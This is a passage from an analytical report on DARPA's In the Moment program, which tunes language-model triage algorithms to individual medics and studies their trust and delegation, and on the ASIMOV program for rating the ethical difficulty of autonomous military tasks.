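Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labeled options as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed each label. Triage has no correct answer about whom to treat, but the labels define a correct answer for a given attribute, such as the option a person high in fairness would choose. The labels come from the researchers' definitions, not from medics' choices, so the results measure how well a model follows a definition.

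Before each scenario, Hu and colleagues gave the model a definition of the attribute and a description of how a person with a high or low level of it behaves. They also developed a voting method in which the model answers five times under instructions for the desired level, with each vote counting as +1, and five times under instructions for the opposite level, with each vote counting as −1.

Subtracting the votes made under the opposite instructions helps when a model tends to choose the same option under both sets, because it removes much of that tendency. Suppose the target is low fairness. Under the low-fairness instructions, the model chooses the fair option three times and favors a friend twice. Under the high-fairness instructions, it chooses the fair option all five times. The fair option scores 3 − 5 = −2 and favoring the friend scores 2 − 0 = 2, so the algorithm favors the friend.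 An ordinary majority vote under the low-fairness instructions would have chosen the fair option.

The following table gives the percentage of choices that matched a high target and a low one.

| Model | No target given (high / low) | Instructions (high / low) | Instructions and voting (high / low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, 7 billion parameters | 61 / 39 | 58 / 39 | 47 / 49 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 55 / 46 | 73 / 64 | 81 / 85 |
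| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55 / 45 | 69 / 55 | 75 / 75 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 49 / 51 | 80 / 76 | 83 / 86 |

Voting improved accuracy more for low targets than for high ones, as one would expect if models lean towards the high options by default. Falcon hardly responded to the instructions. All four models are now old, so these figures are mainly useful as a baseline for later work.

In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found frequent labeling errors in the original scenarios. With funding from In the Moment, they revised the scenarios and expanded the set to 200, with people checking each one. They also tested larger models, which preferred high options even more strongly. Without a target, GPT-4o chose the high option 85.5 percent of the time. When asked for low attributes, it complied in only 22 percent of cases.

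Chen and colleagues' own method has the model list the possible actions and the relevant facts, weigh the facts according to the target, discard those with little weight, and then choose the action with the highest total. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 90.5 percent for high targets and 68 percent for low ones. The improvement is large, but they compared the method with a plain majority vote and not with Kitware's subtraction, which addresses the same imbalance more directly.

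The steps also make some mistakes easy to trace. In one scenario about continuing care, the model recorded the patients' injuries but not that one of them was already prepared for surgery, so it could not apply the attribute.

### Comparing methods with ALIGN

Kitware released ALIGN in 2025 as free software for comparing such algorithms. Users can swap the language model, the scenarios or the target, and view two decisions side by side. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a thief and a bystander who tried to stop him. A car hits both, injuring the thief more seriously. Without a target, the Mistral model treats the thief first because of his injuries. With a target of high moral desert, it treats the bystander and cites his greater "moral merit".

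Ravichandran and colleagues ran three kinds of algorithm on the 62 triage scenarios. The models without a target scored about 50 percent, as one should expect. Each scenario has one high and one low option, and a model that ignores the target gives the same answer for both levels, so it is right for exactly one. Four language models given instructions, but not Kitware's voting method, scored between 65.7 and 75.3 percent. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, did no better than one with 7 billion.

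The best average score, 82.6 percent, came from Kaleido, a language model that other researchers had trained to judge whether an action supports or opposes a given value. Kaleido was right every time on protocol focus but only half the time on fairness, no better than a model that ignored the target. Protocol focus has only three scenarios, each tested with a high and a low target, so its perfect score is based on six decisions. It still counts as much in the average as utilitarianism, which has 42.

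### Choosing the option nearest the target

In the first method, the language model both interprets the target and makes the decision, so its own preferences can influence the choice. In Kitware's next method, the model only scores each option on each attribute, and a simple formula is then used to select an option from the scores.

For a single attribute, the formula picks the option whose score is closest to the target. Suppose the target is a medic's merit focus of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Treating the person who started the fight scores 0.2, and treating the rescuer scores 0.9. The distances from the target are 0.6 and 0.1, so the algorithm picks treating the rescuer.

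With several attributes, the algorithm uses the ordinary geometric distance:

distance = √[(score₁ − target₁)² + (score₂ − target₂)² + …]

Suppose the medic also has an affiliation focus of 0.2.

| Option | Merit focus | Affiliation focus | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Treat patient A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Treat patient B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Patient A is closer to the target on merit, but the algorithm chooses patient B because A's close ties to the unit would suit a medic with a much higher affiliation focus.

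*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the method few-shot comparative regression. "Regression" means predicting a number, and "few-shot" means that the prompt contains a few examples, here five similar scenarios with their scores. "Comparative" means that the model sees all the options together when it scores them. It must write a reason before each score, so a user can check why an option received a 0.9. The algorithm can also reuse the scores for any number of people. If a different surgeon takes over, it only recalculates the distances, whereas the earlier method has to run the language model again with new instructions.

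Adams and colleagues tested this method on the Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC), which contains chatbot answers to moral questions from Reddit, and HelpSteer2, which contains answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and length. They did not test it on triage in their paper. The table shows accuracy over a random sample of targets. Guessing between two answers gives 50 percent accuracy.

| Dataset and size of language model | Target described in the instructions | Few-shot comparative regression |
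|---|---|---|
| MIC, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| MIC, 70 billion | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2, 3 billion | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2, 70 billion | 57.2% | 68.4% |

The new method did better in every row. It also performed about equally well for high and low targets, while the older method again did poorly with low ones. This supports not letting the language model make the final choice. But the accuracy is low for a system meant to act without supervision, since three of the four figures are less than 10 points above guessing. Removing both the examples and the side-by-side comparison lowered accuracy by only about 1 to 2 points.

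These tests were harder than the earlier ones on triage. The triage scenarios test one attribute at a time, and their labels were meant to be obvious. In MIC, a target can combine six moral values, each at one of seven levels, which allows 7⁶ = 117,649 targets. Three paid online workers labeled each answer and often had to judge subtle differences. Kaleido, the best algorithm on triage, hardly beat guessing here. Success with the 62 scenarios therefore may not carry over to real decisions, which usually involve several attributes at once. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* claims that the first phase demonstrated AI that can reliably reflect ethical judgment, but "reliably" is too strong for these published results.

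The distance formula can also turn a mild preference into an absolute rule. If a medic has a merit focus of 0.6 and every question offers one option that scores 0 and another that scores 1, the second is always nearer, so the algorithm will always favor the less blameworthy patient, even if the medic does so in only 60 percent of cases. Choosing the second option at random 60 percent of the time would match the medic's overall rate, but might still favor that patient in the wrong cases.

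The formula also takes no account of medical benefit unless benefit is one of the attributes. DARPA had sketched a design that balances the situation against the person's preferences, which one could write as

value of an option = medical benefit − λ × distance from target

The number λ determines how much the preferences matter. Suppose option A has a benefit of 0.9 and a distance of 0.6, and option B has a benefit of 0.6 and a distance of 0.1. With λ = 0.5, A wins by 0.60 to 0.55. With λ = 1, B wins by 0.50 to 0.30. Somebody would have to decide how much medical benefit to give up for similarity to the medic, and experts may disagree about that too. Adams and colleagues point out that users can replace their formula with another, so a later version could include this trade-off.

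### An alternative: reasoning from past cases

Cohn and colleagues describe a second type of algorithm in the program, which uses case-based reasoning. Parallax presumably built it, since Kitware built the language-model system and DARPA hired only these two teams to develop algorithms. The software stores earlier triage decisions, along with each patient's condition and the decision-maker's profile. When a new patient arrives, it looks for a similar case handled by someone with the desired profile and adapts that decision.

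One attribute in this system is "resolve". For a decision-maker with high resolve, the software favors earlier cases in which the person carried through a plan. For one with low resolve, it favors cases in which the person changed course as conditions changed. The software also simulates how patients may deteriorate, because the best match for a patient now may not be the best in ten minutes.

A case-based system can show its user the earlier case it based a decision on, whereas a language model's stated reason may have little to do with what produced its answer. But case-based reasoning works poorly when a situation is unlike any stored case. Cohn and colleagues do not report which of the two systems matched people's decisions more accurately.

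Turek had expected triage to require methods that do not depend mainly on training data, which he called "notoriously brittle", according to SoldierMod. Kitware's algorithms only partly met this expectation. They needed few triage examples, but their underlying language models had learned from enormous amounts of other text, and that training probably causes some of their difficulties with low targets.

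### Pluralistic alignment

Companies usually align language models by training them on many people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If 60 percent of people prefer one kind of answer and 40 percent another, a single reward score favors the majority, and more data won't change that.

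Pluralistic alignment is the study of how one model can serve people with different values. Adams and colleagues build on a 2024 research agenda in which Sorensen and colleagues call for steerable models, which can adopt a given set of values on request. In the Moment's algorithms are steerable in this sense, and the medic's profile specifies which values to adopt.

Many other researchers steer a model by describing a group the user belongs to. Ravichandran and colleagues tried this with questions from American opinion polls, telling models the respondent's region, education or income. Average accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.4 percent for the Mistral model, but only from 58.6 to 58.8 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model. For people with high incomes, the larger model did considerably worse with the description than without it. A single fact about a person's background evidently reveals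 little about their opinions. Asking people to make decisions, as In the Moment does, should be more informative because it measures the individual, though it takes more of their time.

The program's most distinctive contribution is this link between measurement and steering. Its researchers collected decisions from people with relevant expertise, including military medics and emergency physicians, and used a score to compare them with algorithms' decisions. In most other work, researchers have taken the alignment target from online workers, opinion polls or their own definitions. The targets in the public triage scenarios were also defined by researchers.

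Kitware has released the original triage scenarios and the code for its algorithms. Because the data was open, Chen and colleagues could find and correct errors in the scenarios and test models that Kitware had not used. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the company and its university partners have produced 60 publications from the program.

### From triage to cyber defense

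When the second phase began in April 2025, Kitware extended its work to cybersecurity instead of the planned mass-casualty triage. The company says the phase also involves balancing several attributes that may conflict.

Defenders of computer networks try to preserve confidentiality (outsiders can't read the data), integrity (nobody can tamper with it) and availability (legitimate users can reach it). These aims can conflict. If a hospital suspects that an intruder has entered its patient database, disconnecting the database protects the records but leaves doctors without them. Competent administrators might disagree about whether to do it, much as medics might disagree in their own work.

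Cyber defense is also a good test of whether the approach is as general as its developers claim. A profile of how a medic weighs blame or loyalty probably reveals little about how an administrator weighs a leak against an outage, so the teams need new attributes, questions and experts. One advantage of cyber defense is that software can carry out the actions itself, and researchers can observe the consequences in a realistic simulated network.

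Kitware is testing agents based on language models and others trained by reinforcement learning. For the second kind, the reward could encode an administrator's preferences. An agent that loses ten points for each leaked record and one for each minute of downtime will disconnect a server sooner than an agent with the penalties reversed. Such an agent may need new training for each administrator, whereas the distance formula can switch between people immediately.

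Kitware has also added a step to its scoring method that predicts which attributes are relevant to a decision. The reason is easy to see in triage. Suppose the target is again 0.8 for merit focus and 0.2 for affiliation focus, but neither patient has any connection to the medic's unit. The language model should give both options the same affiliation score, which would leave their order unchanged. If it mistakenly gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the first patient can lose despite a much better match on merit:

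| Option | Merit focus | Mistaken affiliation score | Distance using both | Distance using merit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat first patient | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Treat second patient | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Leaving out affiliation corrects the choice. But predicting which attributes are relevant can introduce new errors, because the algorithm might ignore an attribute that matters to the expert.

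## In the Moment: did alignment lead medics to trust and delegate?

In the Moment's teams can tune an algorithm to decide more like a given medic, at least on written scenarios. DARPA wanted this because it expected medics to trust such an algorithm more and to be more willing to let it decide. The program's researchers have tested this expectation on soldiers and civilians. Participants clearly preferred decision-makers similar to themselves, but similarity was only weakly linked to trust.

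### The targets

DARPA set these preliminary targets in its 2022 solicitation:

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often triage professionals prefer the aligned algorithm to a baseline | 60% | 85% |
| Intraclass correlation between alignment score and reported trust | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| How precisely a team can tune an algorithm | To the largest cluster of experts | To one person |

Elsewhere in the same document, the second preference target is 80 percent instead of 85. A baseline algorithm does not take the attributes into account, and a team could make one by switching them off in its own software. Random choice would favor the aligned algorithm half the time, so the first target is only 10 points above chance.

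DARPA suggested an experiment in which triage professionals would read decisions by an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and an experienced human, without knowing which was which. When DARPA announced the program, Turek explained that the professionals might then say which decision-maker they would delegate to. The evaluation team could propose a different design if it justified the change.

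### The study of military medical staff

The program's main published test appears in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. McVay led the evaluation team at CACI. The slides also list researchers from Kitware, which built algorithms for the program, and from BBN, which developed one of the methods for scoring alignment. The study was therefore not fully independent of the teams whose work it tested.

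The researchers recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and analyzed data from 64. Of the 75, 52 were combat medics, and most of the others were emergency medical technicians, nurses, physician assistants or paramedics. The study had four steps:

1. Participants answered questions that measured their attributes.
2. For each participant, the researchers selected the most similar and the least similar target profile.
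3. Participants reviewed decisions by an algorithm tuned to the similar profile (aligned), one tuned to the dissimilar profile (misaligned), and one with no tuning (baseline).
4. They rated their trust in each, and in forced choices they said whether they would delegate to the aligned algorithm or the baseline.

Aligned algorithms matched their targets significantly better than the baseline on all four attributes tested individually, on several pairs of attributes, and on four-attribute profiles taken from real participants. The advantage held for different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. But DARPA's goal was stricter. It required an algorithm's attributes to fall within a single person's range, and an algorithm can beat the baseline without meeting that goal.

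| Analysis | Result | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, one attribute | r = 0.22 | 189 |
| Trust, several attributes | r = 0.23 | 256 |
| Aligned or baseline, several attributes | Aligned chosen 85% of the time; odds ratio 2.75 | 256 |

The 85 percent preference matches even the phase 2 target. If it comes from the 256 observations in the last row, each of the 64 participants made four choices, and one person's choices are likely to be similar. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points if the choices were independent, and about 9 points if each person's four choices carried no more information than one. Either way, the true rate is well above 60 percent, but we can't tell from this study whether it is above 80 or 85.

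The odds ratio means the odds of preferring the aligned algorithm rose by a factor of 2.75 for each additional unit of alignment. For example, odds of 3 to 1 (75 percent) would rise to 8.25 to 1 (89 percent). The slides don't define the unit, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

In a separate test, participants treated patients in virtual reality, where they could move and act freely. McVay and colleagues report that answers to the attribute questions predicted several behaviors, including the order in which people treated patients and whom they evacuated. This would answer a serious doubt about the method, that people may choose differently on paper than in an emergency. But the slides don't give the size of these effects.

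### How weak the link with trust is

Squaring the correlation r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. Here r = 0.22 and 0.22² = 0.048, so alignment accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. The rest comes from everything else, such as how trusting a participant is in general.

If both quantities follow bell curves, this number means that when two ratings are picked at random, the one with the higher alignment score also has the higher trust about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

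DARPA's target was an intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures how well two sets of values agree, while r measures only how closely they follow a straight line. Suppose three algorithms have alignment scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and receive trust ratings, on the same scale, of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Trust rises with alignment in a straight line, so r = 1. But the ratings are always higher than the scores and rise half as fast, so a common version of the ICC that measures absolute agreement is only 0.29.

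McVay and colleagues don't report an ICC, but for two single measures the standard ICCs can't be higher than r, apart from small corrections for sample size. So if the published values are ordinary correlations, the alignment score missed even the phase 1 target of 0.3.

It may seem odd that participants chose the aligned algorithm so consistently when alignment had so little to do with trust. The two results are compatible, because a forced choice detects small differences. Suppose three medics give these ratings:

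| Medic | Trust in aligned algorithm | Trust in baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Second | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Third | 4.1 | 4.0 |

All three medics would choose the aligned algorithm, so the preference is 100 percent. Yet alignment accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in their ratings, and differences between the medics account for nearly all the rest.

### The civilian pilot

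*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study for the program that tested whether explanations add to the effect of alignment. The 263 participants came from Reddit and Amazon's online labor market and had no medical training. Each made four triage decisions, then judged a fictional decision-maker who faced similar cases and made either the same choice or the opposite one. One group could click a button to see an explanation, another always saw it, and a third received none.

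In the group with the button, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the decision-maker agreed with the participant (p = 0.02). If 40 percent of participants would trust a decision-maker who disagreed with them, that odds ratio means about 55 percent would trust one who agreed. The simple correlations between agreement and trust were again low, at 0.15 for the Reddit sample and 0.22 for the other.

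Even this may overstate the link. The survey included statements about how trustworthy the decision-maker was and how well it matched the participant's own approach. If the statements about matching counted towards the trust rating, some of the correlation is automatic, because participants were partly reporting the similarity that the researchers had created.

The effect of missing explanations was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.64, p = 0.10). Compared with no explanation, a visible one multiplied the estimated odds of higher trust by about 1.47 when the decision-maker disagreed with the participant, but by only 1.09 when it agreed. Smith and colleagues conclude the opposite, that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the decision-maker. The differences between agreement and disagreement were not significant either, so the pilot does not settle how explanations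 and alignment interact.

### The journal paper and the British trial

Summerville, Marti and colleagues presented early work at a conference in May 2025, in *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*. Two of them, Amy Summerville and Alice Leung, also worked on McVay's study. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in October 2025, also concerns triage decisions on which experts disagree. As its title indicates, it similarly found that alignment predicts both trust and delegation.

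That month, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trial with DARPA's equipment and methods, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to ParaData, an archive on Britain's airborne forces, the army's 16 Medical Regiment took part. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how researchers measured the medics' attributes with desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, using simulated mass-casualty events. The AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or conflicted with them. Participants reviewed the lead medic's decisions and said whether they trusted it enough to delegate to it, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

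Dstl's account of the trial, published on 26 March 2026, gives no results. The trial could provide useful evidence because it took place in another country's armed forces and tested whether participants trusted a decision-maker enough to delegate, not only which of two they thought was better.

### From preference to delegation

A forced choice between two algorithms can't show that anyone wants to use either. A medic who would refuse to delegate to any machine still has to choose one, and will probably choose the one whose decisions are closer to their own. Kitware describes the program's goal as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60 to 85 percent. But the solicitation's measure is only a preference over a baseline, which could reach 85 percent even if medics delegated nothing in practice.

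The untuned baseline is also a weak competitor. Comparing the aligned algorithm with it shows whether tuning helps, but a field hospital would compare the algorithm with other medics. DARPA's suggested design included an experienced human for this reason, but the slides by McVay and colleagues list only the aligned, baseline and misaligned algorithms. A more informative test would let each medic make the decision themselves or delegate it to either the aligned algorithm or a colleague.

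Hiding the AI's identity has a similar drawback. It keeps general attitudes towards machines from distorting the comparison, but those attitudes will affect real delegation. Research on these attitudes is mixed. Smith and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bigman and Gray, which found that people prefer humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. They also cite a 2022 study by Candrian and Scherer, which found that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person.

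The trust people report may not match what they do. In a study of military aviators, USAARL, the US Army's Aeromedical Research Laboratory, found that trust in automation did not predict how much participants used it, although using it improved their performance. Flying differs from triage, but the result is a reason to measure actual delegation, preferably over many decisions and after the algorithm has made mistakes. Smith and colleagues also recommend longer studies of this kind.

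### Similarity and competence

Even if medics actually delegated to an algorithm, that would not show that it decides well. Suppose one medic regularly underestimates internal bleeding and another regularly overestimates it. Each may prefer an algorithm that shares their error, because its decisions look right to them. Both medics could then prefer the algorithms aligned with them while their patients died unnecessarily.

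The program's reply is that it deals with decisions that have no right answer. Turek contrasted its approach with the usual practice of basing trust on technical performance, such as error rates. The program's approach is reasonable when two choices are medically equivalent and differ only in values. But a real triage decision usually involves both values and facts. Whether to treat a rescuer before an attacker depends partly on blame, but also on how long each can survive without treatment, which a medic can misjudge.

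DARPA suggested that the algorithm imitate people already trusted to make such decisions, which helps somewhat. But those people's training and experience are evidence of their own competence, not the algorithm's. The algorithm would need a separate test on cases where doctors agree about the right treatment.

Similarity might also have a benefit that preference tests don't measure. *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that AI systems should reason like their users because this makes the systems easier to understand. It also presents survey data in which many users called such similarity "essential" when an AI's reasons mattered to them. A medic who understands an algorithm's reasoning may be better at noticing its mistakes. However, In the Moment's score compares decisions, which can match even when the reasons behind them differ.

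### When imperfect alignment is good enough

People often delegate to others whose values differ from their own. A patient may wish the doctor spent more time on their case but still accept the doctor's decision because the doctor knows more. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines mathematically when such delegation makes sense. It considers how accurate the beliefs of the agent receiving the task are, how closely the agent's values match those of the person delegating, and the agent's reach, meaning the options and situations it has access to.

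In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and receive nothing. Opening it gives her 2 on average, so she always opens it if she decides for herself. Bob can decide for her after seeing one of the two amounts that are not in the box. But his values differ from hers, so opening any box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her, and she doesn't know which.

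These are Alice's averages over all the cases. The last row is a variation in which Bob sees what is in her box.

| Who decides | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice | 2.00 |
| Bob, if he shared her values | 2.33 |
| Bob, with his own values | 1.92 |
| Bob, with his own values but able to see into her box | At least 3.17 |

If Alice delegates to Bob, she gains 0.33 from his partial information but loses 0.42 because his values differ from hers, so she should decide for herself. If he can see into her box, she should delegate to him even though his values are no closer to hers.

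Herrmann and colleagues prove that much stricter conditions apply if Alice wants to delegate every possible decision. If she and Bob share the same values, she needs total trust, meaning that whenever she learns that Bob expects an option to be worth at least some amount, she must expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, she must come to rank the options as Bob does once she learns exactly what he believes and values. This result assumes that both are ideally rational and that the range of decisions is broad enough. Alice can accept considerable misalignment if she delegates only a limited range of decisions.

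These results support DARPA's choice to study a limited task such as triage. They also show why a medic can't decide whether to delegate based on an alignment score alone. An algorithm with a score of 0.7 that reliably detects internal bleeding may serve the medic's own aims better than one with a score of 0.95 that misses it. Participants in McVay's study compared algorithms that differed in how they were tuned, so the study could not measure how much similarity a medic should give up for greater accuracy.

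Reach also matters in a mass-casualty event because software could compare data from 40 patients at once, allowing plans that no single medic could work out in time. But an agent with more options can do more harm. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people can sometimes learn when to delegate by trial and error, but warn that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

Measuring alignment is still valuable, because people can be wrong about how closely an AI shares their preferences. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a person who can either put attention into a decision or delegate it to an AI. The person's loss from an action is the square of its distance from the one they would prefer. Suppose the effort of deciding is equivalent to a loss of 2, and the AI's action would be 2 units away from the preferred one, for a loss of 4. If the person believes the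 distance is only 1, they expect a loss of 1, so they delegate and end up worse off than if they had decided themselves. An accurate alignment score would prevent this mistake by discouraging delegation, but DARPA's headline target counts only preference for aligned algorithms.

### Patients and the Geneva rule

Soon after the program began, journalists asked whether a machine should make such decisions at all. The medical magazine Proto (2022) asked whether an autonomous AI could be the best choice to decide whom to treat first and who can't be saved. Stars and Stripes' *The military wants AI to replace human decision making in battle* (2022) reported the program's argument that removing human biases may save lives. But an algorithm accurately aligned with a medic also copies that medic's biases, including any tendency to favor friends.

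Patients might not accept this, and none of the published studies asked them. Suppose whoever the medic treats first survives, while the one who waits has a 10 percent chance of dying if he is a comrade from the medic's unit and a 40 percent chance if he is a stranger. A soldier who is equally likely to be either patient has a 5 percent chance of dying if the medic treats the stranger first, and 20 percent if the medic treats the comrade first. Soldiers asked in advance would have good reason to reject a preference for comrades, even if every medic had it.

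International law also limits a medic's choices. Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, "only urgent medical reasons" can justify priority in the order of treatment. The article prohibits adverse distinctions based on nationality, political opinions and similar criteria. Treating a lightly wounded comrade before a dying enemy soldier violates the article, whether a medic or an algorithm tuned to that medic makes the choice.

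The conflict is less obvious when the injuries are equally serious. In the British trial, the affiliation question was whether a medic would favor someone from a similar military background "with all injuries being comparable". The medic then has to treat someone first and can't choose by urgency. On a strict reading, the article still doesn't allow the medic to choose by affiliation, though choosing at random would be acceptable.

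Merit focus has the same problem, because the patient to blame for the event may be an enemy attacker, whom the Convention also protects. The other two attributes in McVay's study are easier to defend. A medic may have good medical reasons to search for more patients, and a preference for personal safety doesn't in itself rank one patient above another. The objection applies to two of the four attributes, so it doesn't rule out aligned triage in general.

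### The program's replies

DARPA assigned legal and ethical questions to the program's policy team. In the solicitation, DARPA asked the team to help developers interpret military policy and rules of engagement, and to recommend which policy documents the algorithms should receive. The team was also to lead "DevEthOps," a process for examining the legal, moral and ethical effects of design choices during development, and to hold two outreach events in each phase. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024), a podcast on the program, included contributors from both institutions on the team.

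The team's two roles may conflict. It gives ethical guidance, but DARPA also asked it to recommend changes to military policy that would make the best use of the technology. An adviser who concluded that nobody should use autonomous triage would have little to contribute to those recommendations.

DARPA's answer on who is responsible for the algorithm's decisions is clearest for a field hospital. The senior surgeon would probably be responsible for them, as for everything else in the hospital, and so has a strong reason to check the tuning carefully. It is less clear who would be responsible when a soldier with little training relies on software modeled on experts elsewhere.

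Turek also expected the research to eventually support semi-automated systems that a person could override, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). A medic could use an override to stop an unlawful or mistaken decision. But overrides would be of limited use in the situation DARPA designed the program for, where there may be nobody with the time or training to review each decision.

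The program's methods offer a better answer to the Geneva objection, because they can steer an algorithm away from a preference as well as towards it. Once researchers have measured affiliation focus separately, a commander can set it to zero for every algorithm in the hospital and still let surgeons adjust other attributes. Each algorithm would then follow the law where it is clear and use the surgeon's preferences only where the law leaves room for judgment. Its alignment score would fall for any surgeon who favors comrades, because it would resemble that surgeon less.

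Somebody would have to decide which attributes surgeons may adjust. The policy team's certification model is the natural place to set those limits. A draft is due in about October 2026 if phase 2 lasts the planned 18 months. The model could also require evidence of competence, which preference studies don't provide.

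## ASIMOV: measuring how ethically difficult a military task is

ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is a DARPA program to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. The In the Moment program tunes an algorithm to one person's way of deciding, but a commander also has to judge whether to give a machine the task at all. The name refers to Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction author whose robots follow three ethical laws that fail in many of his stories.

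### Aims and contracts

DARPA published its solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), in January 2024 and planned two 12-month phases. That December, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). The teams were to build tests, not weapons or algorithms for weapons. Military Aerospace's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024) put CoVar's contract at $8 million, and Kitware received $3.9 million.

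DARPA modeled its "Autonomy Readiness Levels" on the Technology Readiness Level, a scale from the 1970s that rates how close a technology is to practical use. Testers could use the new levels to report, for example, that a drone has reached level 5 for reliability in a certain kind of mission. DARPA chose autonomous weapons as the test case because it considered them the most ethically demanding use of autonomy. The program manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

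### The Pentagon's five principles

The benchmarks start from five principles for AI that the Defense Department adopted in February 2020. Lopez, in *Pentagon Adopts Five Principles Of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, gives their full wording, which amounts to the following:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI |
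| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias |
| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods and data are open to audit |
| Reliable | Each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness in them |
| Governable | The department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that misbehaves |

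The advisory board that drafted the principles recommended "human or automated" deactivation. According to Military Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020), the department removed those words, so the final text doesn't specify who or what must be able to switch the system off. Anyone who wants to test for governability has to settle that first. Several of the principles also concern the conduct of developers and officials, which a simulated mission can't reveal.

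### From a principle to a score

The method in the solicitation has five steps:

1. Researchers break each principle into attributes, then into particular behaviors, and finally into observables, which are things that software can record. Examples are whether the system identified the target correctly and whether it checked a list of protected sites.
2. They describe a task, such as finding a ground target from the air, and use a simulator to generate many variants. They might change the weather, the rules of engagement or the enemy's attempts at deception.
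3. They rate the ethical difficulty of each variant.
4. They run the autonomous system in the simulator and record its decisions. Through "test ports" in its software, they also record the intermediate steps that led to them.
5. They combine the observables into a readiness level for each principle.

Test ports require access to a system's internal workings, so DARPA limited the teams to open-source or otherwise transparent algorithms. A neural network that turns camera images directly into decisions might have no intermediate step that corresponds to considering a nearby hospital.

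DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks themselves:

| Measure | Meaning | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios the benchmark can measure | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which it returns the correct level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far a team can cut the number of inputs while keeping 90% of the coverage | None | Not yet set |

In DARPA's example of repeatability, 30 of 50 nearly identical scenarios receive the same scores, which gives 60 percent. By that calculation, a benchmark that gave every scenario the same level would score 100 percent. The definition in the table avoids this by counting only correct levels, but applying it requires already knowing how difficult each scenario is, which is what the program set out to measure.

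### What a difficulty scale must capture

Suppose a commander sends a drone to find a truck carrying a rocket launcher and mark it for attack. Testers vary how certain the drone can be that the truck carries a launcher, and how many civilians are close enough to be killed. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

| Case | Certainty that it is a launcher | Civilians nearby | Decision |
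|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0 | Easy: mark it |
| B | 99% | 3 | Hard: commanders may disagree on whether the harm is excessive |
| C | 99% | 200 | Easy: don't mark it |
| D | 60% | 0 | Hard: a second look may settle the question, but the launcher may fire first |

Adding civilians makes the decision harder at first, then easier. A scale that adds points for each civilian would wrongly rate case C as the hardest. But a mistake in case C would be catastrophic, so testers need to report the stakes separately from the difficulty.

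The two conditions also affect each other. If the truck is not a launcher, the people in it are probably civilians. With two people inside, the expected number of civilians in the truck is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 in case A and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 in case D, although neither case has any civilians nearby. Testers therefore can't rate certainty and civilian presence separately and then add the ratings.

Finally, DARPA asked for ethical performance to be measured separately from technical performance, because a drone can make good decisions even when it can't see clearly. Fog may lower the drone's certainty from 99 to 60 percent, but the drone still behaves well if it detects its uncertainty and requests help.

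### The teams' approaches

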